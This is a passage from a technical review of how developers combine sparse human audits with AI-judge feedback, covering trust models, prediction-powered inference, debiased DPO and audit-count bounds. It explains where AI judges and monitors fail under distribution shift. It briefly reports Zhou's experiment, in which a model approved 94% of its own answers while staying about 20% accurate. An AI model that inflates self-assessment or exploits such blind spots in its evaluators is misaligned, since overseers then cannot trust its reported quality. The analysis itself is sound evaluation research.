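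A comparison with an agent that ignores the evaluators and learns only from audits would have been more informative. Ghasemi and Crowley list this agent among their baselines and rightly describe it as a test of how much the unaudited feedback contributes, but they report no result for it. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the feedback helped.

There is some reason to expect that an agent needs fewer audits to learn which evaluators to trust than to learn the task directly. Auditing 5% of 5,000 rounds gives about 250 audits. An agent that learned from these alone would have about 50 audits for each action, from which to estimate 20 numbers. Each trust model also has 20 numbers to estimate, but it learns from all 250 audits because every evaluator scores every action. This advantage grows with the number of actions and would disappear if there were only one or two.

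The other useful comparison would be with a method, such as ESA, that uses audits but gives each evaluator a single trust score. Such a method might have done well here because two evaluators were honest in every context, so an agent could find them and ignore the rest. To show that context matters, the simulation would need a panel in which no evaluator is reliable everywhere. For example, five evaluators might be honest only in one half of the contexts and the other five only in the other half. All ten would then have the same overall accuracy, so a single score per evaluator would not help the agent choose between them.

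### What happens when most audits come back good?

CESA-LinUCB treats an evaluator as reliable when its scores are close to the audit results. This causes a problem as the agent improves. The agent chooses more good actions, so more audits return 1, and an evaluator that scores every action 1 agrees with most audits.

Over many audits, an evaluator's trust score in a given context settles near the share of audits it agrees with. If the share of good actions among the audits rises from 20% to 90%, trust in the evaluator who approves everything rises from 0.20 to 0.90, overtaking trust in the careful evaluator from the earlier example, which stays at 0.85. The useless evaluator looks trustworthy only because the agent has improved.

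The damage is limited at first, because someone who approves everything adds about the same amount to every action's score. But real differences between actions become harder to see. Suppose two careful evaluators have trust scores of 0.85 and five approvers have 0.90. The careful pair then has only 27% of the total weight, so if they score one action 0.8 higher than another, the combined scores differ by about 0.2. If one of the actions later gets worse, for instance because a new version of a language model gives worse answers, the approvers will hide most of the change until enough audits find bad results to lower their trust scores again.

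The problem also affects the method's guarantee, which assumes that an audit's label is right more than half the time about whether an evaluator deserves trust in that context. For an evaluator who approves everything, the label is right only when the audited action was bad. The assumption therefore fails once the agent chooses good actions at least half the time, which the guarantee is supposed to ensure.

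In the simulation, trust in the five approvers stayed low. That fits the rule as printed only if most of the audited actions still counted as bad, or if the code measured agreement differently. Ghasemi and Crowley do not define how close a score must be to z. This also matters for honest evaluators, because an honest score of 0.7 for a fairly good action is further from 1 than an approver's automatic 1.0.

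A developer could give bad audits more weight, as in the earlier correction to ESA, but bad audits become scarce as the agent improves, and the few that remain are spread over all the contexts. It would help to also audit some of the actions the agent rejected and have the evaluators score them, because this supplies bad examples however good the agent becomes.

### Learning where an AI judge agrees with people

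Two related projects have tried to learn from real data where an AI judge is reliable. Both use comparisons from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. An AI judge also chooses between the two answers, and the method gives each comparison a trust score, which estimates how likely it is that the judge picked the answer people preferred. If the score is too low, the method reverses the judge's choice.

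To describe a comparison, both methods use a reward model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then subtract the list for the answer the judge rejected from the list for the one it preferred. The difference represents what the judge treated as an improvement. If people tend to prefer certain kinds of improvement, the comparisons that the judge got right should resemble one another.

*Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents PUAUDIT, a method that starts with a set of comparisons for which the human choice is known and discards about half of them as atypical. It then matches the rest to unlabelled comparisons so that the total dissimilarity between matched comparisons is as small as possible. The developer sets in advance what share of the unlabelled comparisons to match. PUAUDIT keeps the judge's choice where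 the match is strong and reverses it where the match is weak.

In the main test, PUAUDIT raised the agreement between people and a small judge, Mistral 7B, by 8 to 26 points on six types of question. For Qwen2.5 7B, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 6.9. Mistral's largest gain, from 37.6% to 63.5%, was on questions that fitted no other type. Reversing all of Mistral's choices on those questions would have done almost as well, at 62.4%, and a few dozen audits would have been enough to discover that.

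The main results also list a 12-point loss on mathematics for Llemma, a third small judge. The appendix gives the same figures for a test that added irrelevant text to the answers, and reports a gain of about one point without that text.

PUAUDIT is sensitive to its settings, including which model turns answers into numbers. Zhang and colleagues compared four such models, starting from an average agreement of 69.4%. Their preferred reward model raised agreement by 4.5 points, and a general-purpose text model raised it by 1.4. Another general-purpose model lowered it by 8.1 points, and the fourth caused PUAUDIT to reverse every choice, which cut agreement to 30.6%.

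The share of comparisons to match is just as important. In one test, the judge agreed with people 78% of the time:

| Share matched | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | −16.3 points |
| 70% | −3.2 points |
| 90% | +3.1 points |
| 99% | +0.7 points |

Zhang and colleagues recommend setting the share to the judge's estimated rate of agreement, which would be 78% here. That lies between a setting that did harm and one that helped, and interpolating linearly between them suggests that 78% would have made almost no difference. The number of verified comparisons mattered less than the share. Using 1% of those available lowered agreement by 3.7 points, but using anywhere from 2% to 60% raised it by more than three points.

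AURA, which Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, developed with several of the same researchers, chooses its own audits and works in rounds. In each round, it:

1. trains a small neural network to predict where the judge agrees with people;
2. adjusts each prediction according to those for similar comparisons and the similarity to verified ones;
3. passes some of the confidence from reliable comparisons to uncertain ones nearby;
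4. asks people about a few more comparisons, favouring uncertain ones and ones unlike those already checked.

It stops when the estimates settle down or the budget runs out.

With about 95 to 100 human labels, AURA raised the agreement of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with people by 2.4 to 3.6 points on coding, mathematics and factual questions. With about 260 to 290 labels, it raised that of Qwen and Mistral by 21 to 24 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained standard classifiers on the same reward-model features. The table shows the best known of these, a random forest, with 80% of the labels. The PUAUDIT study used datasets of the same size from the same sources, or nearly the same size for MT-Bench, and its judges' starting accuracy was within half a point of the figures here:

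| Judge and material | Comparisons | Judge alone | PUAUDIT | Random forest, 80% of labels | AURA, about 3% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, coding | 8,884 | 53.7% | 55.2% | 60.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 9,145 | 55.1% | 56.9% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| Mistral, coding | 8,240 | 50.3% | 52.1% | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 8,361 | 50.5% | 54.2% | 64.1% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, MT-Bench | about 2,570 | 77.8% | 80.0% | 77.7% | 81.0% |

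The results for Qwen and Mistral are hard to explain. On Qwen's coding comparisons, the random forest reached 60% with 7,107 labels, while AURA reached 78% with 279 labels and the same features. With 25 times as many labels, an ordinary classifier should have found most of whatever pattern AURA found, even if AURA is the better method. Zhang and colleagues present the gap as evidence of AURA's efficiency and don't investigate its cause. The results for GPT-5.4-mini on mathematics look more normal, with the random forest reaching 66.8% with 2,329 labels and AURA reaching 65.6% with 99. The gains of about three points for the stronger judges are therefore a safer guide to what a developer could expect.

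Neither study also includes the reward model's own choices as a baseline. The reward model was trained on preferences between answers, so it might have picked the human-preferred answer more often than the weak judges did. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning where the judge was reliable and how much came from consulting a second, better judge.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of AURA one at a time, using Gemini's judgments of coding answers. The full method raised accuracy by 3.3 points. With randomly chosen audits, it still raised accuracy by 2.8 points. That 0.5-point difference is small compared with the 2.8-point range between repeated runs of AURA on the same data. Without the step that passes confidence between comparisons, AURA reversed about 2,250 of the 2,820 choices and accuracy fell by ten points. A developer who held back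 no verified labels for testing might not notice such a failure.

In AURA's simulations, the method worked well when the judge's correct and incorrect choices formed distinct groups. When the groups overlapped and there were many features, it lowered the judge's accuracy, because nearby comparisons no longer had much in common.

### Sending each item to the better evaluator

A developer can also use context to decide who should judge an item. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by the language model Gemini. High-quality human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these labels as the truth.

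The AI evaluator split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its rating, and the share of valid attempts that gave this verdict became its confidence. If 40 of 50 valid attempts rated a sentence accurate, its confidence was 80%. People recruited online also rated each sentence, 5.5 times on average.

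The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences and the majority of the human raters about 80.6%. A single trust score for each would therefore favour the AI on everything. But when we divide the sentences by the AI's confidence, people turn out to be better on one part (the figures in the first row follow from the other two):

| Sentences | Number | AI | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
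| AI confidence of 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Using the human majority for the 280 low-confidence sentences and the AI for the rest was 89.3% accurate. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so this figure slightly overstates the accuracy to expect on new ones. However, a range of other thresholds below 74% were also more accurate than the AI alone.

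This method is much simpler than CESA-LinUCB. It uses one feature, the AI's confidence, and needs verified labels only to find the confidence level at which people become more accurate than the AI. A single threshold should take far fewer audits to learn than a trust model with 20 features for every evaluator.

Its main weakness is that it misses the AI's confident mistakes. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were in the high-confidence group, which people never saw. A trust model that used the subject or wording of a sentence might catch some of these errors, but one that relied on the AI's confidence alone could not.

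Jain and colleagues then tried to help raters with the 280 difficult sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they became more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked better. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had rated correctly and did not fall on the others.

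With this help, the human majority judged 84.5% of the 280 sentences correctly, and the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because the unassisted ratings used for comparison were collected in an earlier round from the same pool of raters. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance.

By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were on their own. Individual raters' unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, so a trust score calculated from the first round would have been almost eight points too low for the same pool of people.

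## Should unaudited feedback be reweighted or corrected?

Reweighting evaluators by trust score works only if every context that matters has at least one reliable evaluator. Suppose five evaluators all overrate long answers about drug doses, by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. However a developer divides the weight among them, the combined score will be at least 0.1 too high.

Bias correction can work even if every evaluator is biased, because it subtracts their average error. But the audited answers must be representative of the answers the developer wants to correct.

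### Misplaced trust and misplaced doubt

A trust model can mistakenly trust a biased evaluator or ignore a good one. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that trusting a biased evaluator is much worse.

Take one action in one context, with a true reward of r. Evaluator m gives it a score of r + bₘ plus random noise, where bₘ is the evaluator's bias. CESA-LinUCB estimates r from the average of all the scores so far, weighted by the trust scores wₘ. (It also shrinks the estimate slightly, but this effect fades as feedback accumulates.) If the weights stay the same, the expected estimate is:

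r + (Σ wₘbₘ) ÷ (Σ wₘ)

More rounds multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the error stays. Noise does average out. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical errors are:

| Rounds | Two honest evaluators, equal weight | One of them ignored | One honest (80% of weight), one with a bias of 0.3 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.065 |
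| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.060 |

An agent that ignores an honest evaluator needs twice as many rounds to reach the same precision. If it trusts the biased one, an error of 0.06 remains however much feedback it collects. More generally, keeping a share ρ of the honest feedback multiplies the agent's uncertainty by 1/√ρ, so keeping only a quarter of that feedback doubles the uncertainty.

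The proof assumes that the agent gives biased evaluators no weight when it doubts an honest one. CESA-LinUCB's trust scores never reach zero, so doubting an honest evaluator can also do lasting harm. If an honest evaluator has a trust score of 0.9 and a biased one 0.1, the biased one has 10% of the influence. If the honest evaluator's score falls to 0.3, the biased one's share rises to 25%, even though its own score is still 0.1. A developer can prevent this by setting every trust score below some threshold to zero.

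Ghasemi and Crowley also conclude that misplaced trust makes latent regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but this happens only if the bias favours the worse action by enough to make it score higher. Suppose an evaluator who approves everything has 40% of the weight and the rest is honest. A good action worth 0.9 then scores 0.94, and a worse one worth 0.5 scores 0.70. Both estimates are too high, but the agent still picks the right action.

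They recommend a conservative threshold for trust. How conservative depends on how much feedback there is. Suppose an honest evaluator and one with a bias of b have each scored an action n times, with the same noise as before. Averaging the two halves the variance but adds an error of b/2, so it beats using the honest evaluator alone only if:

b < 0.3 × √(2/n)

An evaluator with a bias of up to 0.1 is worth including when evaluators have given 18 scores each, but the limit falls to 0.01 at 1,800 scores each. A threshold that works early in training will therefore be too lenient later. But a developer with 50 audits knows an evaluator's average error only to within about 0.04, so they can't tell a bias of 0.01 from none. A strict threshold can also leave some contexts with no trusted evaluator. The developer then has to leave those contexts out of training, pay for more audits there, or correct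 the feedback.

### Subtracting the average error

The true average over a set of items equals the judge's average plus the average difference between the truth and the judge's verdict. A developer knows the judge's average exactly, because the judge has seen every item, and can estimate the average difference from a random sample of audits:

estimate = judge's average over all items + average of (truth − verdict) over audited items

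*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a general method for combining a few verified labels with many machine predictions. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the method's formula for estimating an average is identical to one survey statisticians have used since the 1970s.

Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 outputs, and a developer audits 400 of them at random:

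| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 250 | 70 | 320 |
| Judge rejected | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

The 70 wrong approvals outnumber the 10 wrong rejections by 60, which is 15% of the audits. The corrected estimate is therefore 80% − 15% = 65%.

The audits alone also give 65% (260 of 400). The two estimates agree because the judge approved the same share of the audited outputs as of the whole set. Comparing those shares helps show when the audited outputs are an unusual sample. If the judge had approved 83% of the audited outputs, those outputs would probably have been slightly better than the rest, and the correction would have lowered the audit-only estimate by three points.

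This contribution turns out to be small. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is the following for the audits alone:

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.024

For the corrected estimate, the uncertainty comes from the judge's errors. These are +1 on 70 outputs, −1 on 10 and 0 on the other 320, so their variance is 80/400 − 0.15² = 0.1775:

√(0.1775 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.021

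The 95% interval shrinks from about 4.7 points either side of 65% to about 4.1. A developer without the judge would need to audit about 513 outputs instead of 400 to get the same precision, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts save roughly 110 audits.

A worse judge can make the estimate less precise than the audits alone, as *PPI++* (2023) notes. If the judge had tossed a coin for each output, the standard error would have been 0.035. The solution is to multiply the judge's contribution by a number λ:

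estimate = audited average + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average over audited items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The best value is the covariance between truth and verdict divided by the variance of the verdicts. In the example, that value is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 0.020.

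*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a judge reduces the number of verified labels needed by a fraction of about R², here the squared correlation between verdict and truth. The judge in the example agrees with 80% of the audits, but its R² is only 0.30, so 280 audits with the judge are about as informative as 400 without it. A judge that approves everything doesn't reduce the number needed at all, while one that is always wrong gets a λ of −1 and makes the estimate exact, whereas ESA could only ignore it.

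The savings are most limited for the strongest models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

### Unequal audit probabilities

Subtracting a plain average works if every item has the same chance of being audited. A developer may want to audit risky items more often, which makes the audited items unrepresentative. In the example with 900 everyday questions and 100 drug questions, suppose the model answers 90% of the everyday questions and 60% of the drug questions correctly, or 87% overall. If the developer audits 5% of the everyday answers and half of the drug answers, the audited set has about 45 everyday answers and 50 drug answers,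 and only 74% of them are correct.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each audited answer 1/p times, where p is its audit probability. Each everyday audit then counts for 20 answers and each drug audit for two:

right answers ≈ (40.5 × 20) + (30 × 2) = 870 of 1,000

The weighted estimate is right on average because an item with true value y contributes y/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is p × y/p = y.

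This estimate ignores the judge. *Augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW) starts from the judge's verdict on every item and uses audits only to correct the errors:

unaudited item: verdict

audited item: verdict + (truth − verdict) ÷ p

Suppose the judge approves a bad answer, so the verdict is 1 and the truth is 0, and the audit probability p is 5%. The answer contributes 1 if nobody audits it and 1 − 1/0.05 = −19 if somebody does. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the true value. The same cancellation happens whatever the verdict is, so the judge's quality affects only the variance of the estimate. If p is the same for every item, AIPW reduces to the subtraction in the previous example. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows that the prediction-powered estimates all belong to the AIPW family.

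The cancellation works only if the audit probabilities are known and above zero. If the developer believes p is 5% but it is actually 2.5%, the audits remove only half of the judge's bias. If some kind of answer has no chance of being audited, the judge's errors on it remain in the estimate and cannot be detected from the data.

The verdict in the formula can be any prediction, including a trust-weighted average of a panel. A developer can therefore combine the two approaches, using reweighting to reduce the errors and AIPW to remove the remaining bias. But a trust model's predictions shouldn't be corrected with the same audits it was trained on, because a flexible model can fit those audits so closely that there seems to be no error left to correct. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, avoid this with *cross-fitting*, which divides the items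 into groups and predicts each group with a model trained only on audits from the others.

### Correcting the loss that a model trains on

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss (a measure of how badly it does) over many examples, so it can tolerate errors on individual items if they cancel out. A developer can correct this average like any other. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The loss on a pair falls as the model comes to favour the answer the evaluator preferred.

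Their method, DB-DPO, uses many pairs with AI labels and a smaller number with both AI and human labels:

corrected loss = average loss with AI labels − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The second average covers only the pairs with both labels. Suppose that, in comparisons between a long and a short answer, the AI prefers the long one 80% of the time and people prefer it 50% of the time. If w is 1, the correction has the same effect as changing the average AI label from 0.8 to 0.5, so the model no longer learns to prefer longer answers.

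The weight w plays the same role as 1/p in inverse-probability weighting. The human-labelled pairs may come from an older dataset with different kinds of answers. For each pair, w is the probability that the source of the AI-labelled pairs would produce it, divided by the probability that the source of the human-labelled pairs would. Pairs that are rare in the human data but common in the AI data therefore count for more.

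Xia and colleagues prove that the trained model approaches the best one available as both datasets grow. The main assumptions are that:

- both datasets draw their prompts from the same distribution;
- human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards determines the chance that people prefer one of them;
- any answer that can appear in the AI data can also appear in the human data, without extreme weights;
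- the model is not too flexible, and its rewards have an upper limit.

The limit on rewards prevents a model that could memorise the pairs where the AI and human labels disagree from lowering its corrected loss indefinitely. On these pairs, the losses under the two labels differ by exactly the margin by which the model has come to favour one answer over the other. The correction therefore pushes this margin towards the human choice with constant force, however large it already is.

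In the error bound, the number of human labels n appears only in the ratio ν/n, where ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves the number of human labels needed. Another term depends on errors in w, and collecting more labels reduces it only if the estimates of w improve.

Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO with three planted biases. The AI judge favoured the first answer when judging the sentiment of film reviews, the longer answer when judging summaries, and answers that it would have been likely to write itself when judging dialogue. It agreed with the target labels 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the data had target labels. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat a comparison text:

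| Task and judge of the results | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between mixed labels and a full set of target labels. But the target labels came from other AI models, so the experiment shows that the method can align a model with a chosen evaluator, and is weaker evidence that it can align one with people. Claude Haiku 5.5 both supplied the target labels for summaries and dialogue and judged the results, so the smaller gains when GPT-6 Luna was the judge are the more independent test. Each figure comes from a single training run, and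 the dialogue results have a margin of error of about 1.9 points, not counting variation between runs.

The main comparisons don't include a model trained only on the 20% of target labels. Without one, we can't tell whether adding the corrected AI labels improved on training with those labels alone, or whether the correction mostly limited the damage from the AI labels.

On summaries, DB-DPO beat ordinary DPO at every share of target labels tested, from 5% to 30%, but its gains were smallest at 5%. That share is about 740 labels from a pool of 14,764 prompts, and DB-DPO's margin there was 2.4 points with Haiku as the judge and 0.4 with GPT-6 Luna. At the default share of 20%, estimating w instead of setting it to 1 added only about half a point.

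A second method, DIPO, estimates how often people would prefer the current model's answers to those of the starting model. It takes the AI judge's estimate and subtracts the judge's bias on the human-labelled pairs, weighted by how likely the two models are to produce those answers, so the weights change as the model trains. DIPO does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption, but its results were less consistent. On summaries, it beat its uncorrected baseline by 4.3 points with Haiku as the evaluator but lost by 0.6 with GPT-6 Luna. With 30% target labels, it lost by 5.3 points with GPT-6 Luna as the evaluator.

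Xia and colleagues also limited DIPO's weights to between 0.8 and 1.25. This stops a few pairs from dominating the correction but leaves some of the bias in place. Their theory uses unlimited weights. The variant DIPO+, which adds a term based on target labels alone, beat the baseline in every test. Its default setting also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the extra labels may not explain all of the gain.

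*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to models that generate images. Its gains were largest when the AI labels were furthest from human preferences, as we would expect if the correction was removing bias.

### A correction learned on one model may fail on another

In the example with 400 audits, the judge overstated the share of good outputs by 15 points. It approved 96% of the good outputs and rejected half of the bad ones. Suppose further training raises the true share of good outputs from 65% to 90%, while the judge keeps exactly the same error rates. It will now approve:

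0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 50% ≈ 91.5%

The judge overstates quality by only 1.5 points because it has fewer bad outputs to approve. A developer who kept subtracting 15 points would report 76.5% and miss more than half of the improvement.

Using the judge's sensitivity and specificity avoids this particular problem:

corrected rate = (approval rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 90% for the improved model. But it still requires the judge's error rates to be the same on both models' outputs. Ameur and colleagues examined what happens when they differ, in the case of agents, which are AI systems that complete tasks through a series of actions, such as visiting web pages. They cite an analysis of three AI judges on a benchmark of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

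Suppose a developer measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity at 85% on short attempts. Agent A also makes short attempts and succeeds 50% of the time. Agent B makes longer ones and succeeds 60% of the time, but the judge recognises only half of its successes:

| | True success rate | Judge's approval rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 60% | 36% | 30% |

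The correction moves Agent B's score further from the truth and leaves the better agent 20 points behind. Ameur and colleagues derive the general formula for this bias. With θ for the agent's true success rate, it is:

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] ÷ J

J is the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the original outputs, and the changes are measured from those outputs to the new agent's. For Agent B, this gives 0.6 × (−0.35) ÷ 0.7 = −0.30. Auditing more of the original outputs would not remove the bias, because it would only give more precise estimates of error rates that don't apply to the new agent. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge can make the bias worse, because it reinforces the verdict the judge usually gives on each kind of attempt.

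In a simulation of four agents, a correction that used the exact error rates for other outputs had a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. AIPW with random audits of each agent's own attempts kept the bias below 0.3 points.

Learning separate error rates for different kinds of attempt helped, but required many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools. With 600 verified labels, only 21% of the new agent's attempts belonged to kinds with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, the average error fell to 7.7 points. When 12% of the new agent's attempts were audited, AIPW had an average error of about two points. These figures don't show which method needs fewer labels in total, because the number of audits depends on how many attempts the agent makes. The data were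 also partly simulated.

A correction pooled across several models also fails when the judge overstates some models' accuracy more than others'. Suppose two models are both right 65% of the time, but the judge reports 70% for one and 90% for the other because it prefers the second model's style. With equal numbers of audits from each, the average overstatement is 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from both scores gives 55% and 75%, which leaves a 20-point gap between equally accurate models. Mozer shows that estimating a separate correction for each model removes this bias, but adding more audits to the pool doesn't reduce it.

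A developer can sometimes reuse a correction after checking it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learned how a judge's scores related to verified labels from GPT-5 on one model's answers. They then used a small number of labels for each other model's answers to test whether the correction's average error was still zero. The correction passed for a near-copy of the first model, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful, overrating its answers by 0.31 on average. When the test fails, they recommend learning a new correction or declining to report a score. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a small sample can miss a modest change and errors on different kinds of answer can cancel out.

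Training makes this harder because every update changes the model, often so that it produces more outputs that the judge overrates. In Zhou's experiment, the share of its own answers that a model approved rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Subtracting the initial error of 52 points from the final approval rate would have given an estimated accuracy of 42%, more than twice the true figure.

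## How many audits are enough?

In the example of 1,000 questions, only about five of the 50 audits cover drug doses, where Evaluator A is right 30% of the time and Evaluator B 85%. If their errors are independent, B will match more of the five audits than A about 95% of the time, so five audits are usually enough to choose between them. If their accuracies were 50% and 60%, B would match more audits than A only about half the time.

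The number of audits needed depends on how large a difference the developer wants to detect and how often the relevant items come up.

### Waiting for the first audit

Suppose a problem region, such as questions about drug doses for infants, holds a share μ of all items. In each round, the chance of auditing an item from that region is p × μ, so the first such audit takes this many rounds on average:

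1 ÷ (p × μ)

With p = 5% and μ = 2%, the region's first audit takes 1,000 rounds on average. The region still has a 37% chance of having no audit after that many rounds, and it takes about 3,000 rounds to reduce that chance to 5%.

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that any method needs a number of rounds of this order to tell their two worlds apart. They treat the number of audits needed inside the region as a constant. This is reasonable if one audit is enough, as it was for the red and blue pairs of evaluators. But when audits are noisy and the better action passes only slightly more often, their calculation gives a number proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two actions. With a gap of 0.1, the region needs on the order of 100 audits, which take 100,000 rounds.

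### Separating good evaluators from bad ones

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. If an evaluator has judged n randomly audited items, then:

chance that its observed accuracy is at least g below its true accuracy ≤ exp(−2ng²)

Suppose a developer trusts any evaluator that matches more than half of the audits. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 60% fails this test only if its observed accuracy is at least 10 points too low. With n audits, the chance of this is at most exp(−2n × 0.1²), which equals 5% when n = ln(20) ÷ 0.02, or about 150 audits. With that many audits, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 40% also has at most a 5% chance of passing.

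Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher number of audits than necessary because it applies to any kind of score. For right-or-wrong verdicts, an exact calculation gives about 65. However, an evaluator who tosses a coin will still pass this test about half the time. To reject the coin-tosser 95% of the time and still accept the evaluator who is right 60% of the time in 95% of cases, a developer needs a higher pass mark and about 270 audits.

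One audit scores every evaluator who judged the item, so evaluators can share audits. Auditing ten evaluators separately would take 1,500 audits. With shared audits, the developer only has to allow for ten chances of a mistake instead of one, which can be done by giving each evaluator a tenth of the 5% error allowance. This raises the requirement to ln(200) ÷ 0.02, or about 265 audits. That number is enough even if the evaluators make their mistakes on the same items. For a hundred evaluators, the requirement would be about 380.

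| True accuracy | Audits for one evaluator | Audits for ten evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 17 |
| 70% | 38 | 67 |
| 60% | 150 | 265 |
| 55% | 600 | 1,060 |

These audits all have to come from the context in question. If a developer audits at random and wants 265 audits in a region that holds 2% of items, they will need about 13,250 audits in total. At p = 5%, that takes 265,000 rounds. If the developer knows where the region is, auditing it more heavily would take far fewer audits.

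### The regret bound for CESA-LinUCB

Counting works when the developer has already divided the items into contexts. CESA-LinUCB, which learns from audits how each evaluator's reliability varies with an item's features, has to find the boundaries itself. Ghasemi and Crowley limit its latent regret over T rounds as follows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

latent regret ≤ √(T × D ÷ p) + d × √T + ε × T

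Here d is the number of features and D is the *VC dimension* of the trust model, a measure of how complicated a boundary it can draw. D is the largest number of contexts that the model could divide into trusted and untrusted in every possible way. For a straight boundary, D is d + 1.

The √(T × D ÷ p) term is the cost of trusting the wrong evaluators, and its derivation has three steps:

1. After t rounds, the agent has about p × t audits.
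2. A trust model fitted to n audits misjudges an evaluator in roughly √(D/n) of contexts, which is √(D ÷ (p × t)) by round t.
3. Adding up 1/√t over T rounds gives at most 2√T, so the agent trusts a wrong evaluator in roughly 2 × √(T × D ÷ p) rounds. Each of these costs at most 1.

The d × √T term is the usual loss from learning the rewards themselves, which the agent would incur even if every evaluator were honest. The ε × T term comes from the definition of reliability, which allows a trusted evaluator a bias of up to ε. With ε = 0.01, this term is 100 over 10,000 rounds, and more audits don't reduce it.

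The bound is much too loose to predict actual regret. With 20 features, 5,000 rounds and audits on 5% of them, the first two terms come to about 1,450 and 1,410, while latent regret in the simulation levelled off near 100. The bound is more useful for showing how regret scales with T and p. Dividing the audit term by T gives an average loss per round of √(D/N), where N is the total number of audits. This loss therefore depends on the number of audits rather than the share of items they cover, and halving it takes four times as many audits. Similarly, the number of ratings that Steinhardt and colleagues require from their manager does not depend on the size of the collection.

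The proof also describes a slightly better algorithm than CESA-LinUCB, because it ignores the lasting effect of misplaced trust on the running totals and assumes that an evaluator correctly classed as unreliable has almost no influence. Recalculating the totals with the latest trust scores and setting low scores to zero, as suggested earlier, would bring CESA-LinUCB closer to the algorithm in the proof.

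### Is the dependence on p the best possible?

Ghasemi and Crowley say the 1/√p in their bound cannot be improved in general, because it matches the minimum in their impossibility theorem. But that minimum, 1/(p × μ), is a number of rounds, not an amount of regret, and it contains no square root.

A square root does appear if the reward gap can be very small. Suppose an audit finds the better action good with probability ½ + Δ/2 and the worse one good with probability ½ − Δ/2. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² audits in the region, or 1/(p × μ × Δ²) rounds. The hardest gap is one that the agent is only just starting to detect when the run ends:

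Δ = 1 ÷ √(p × μ × T)

The region comes up μ × T times, so the regret is a fixed fraction of:

Δ × μ × T = √(μ × T ÷ p)

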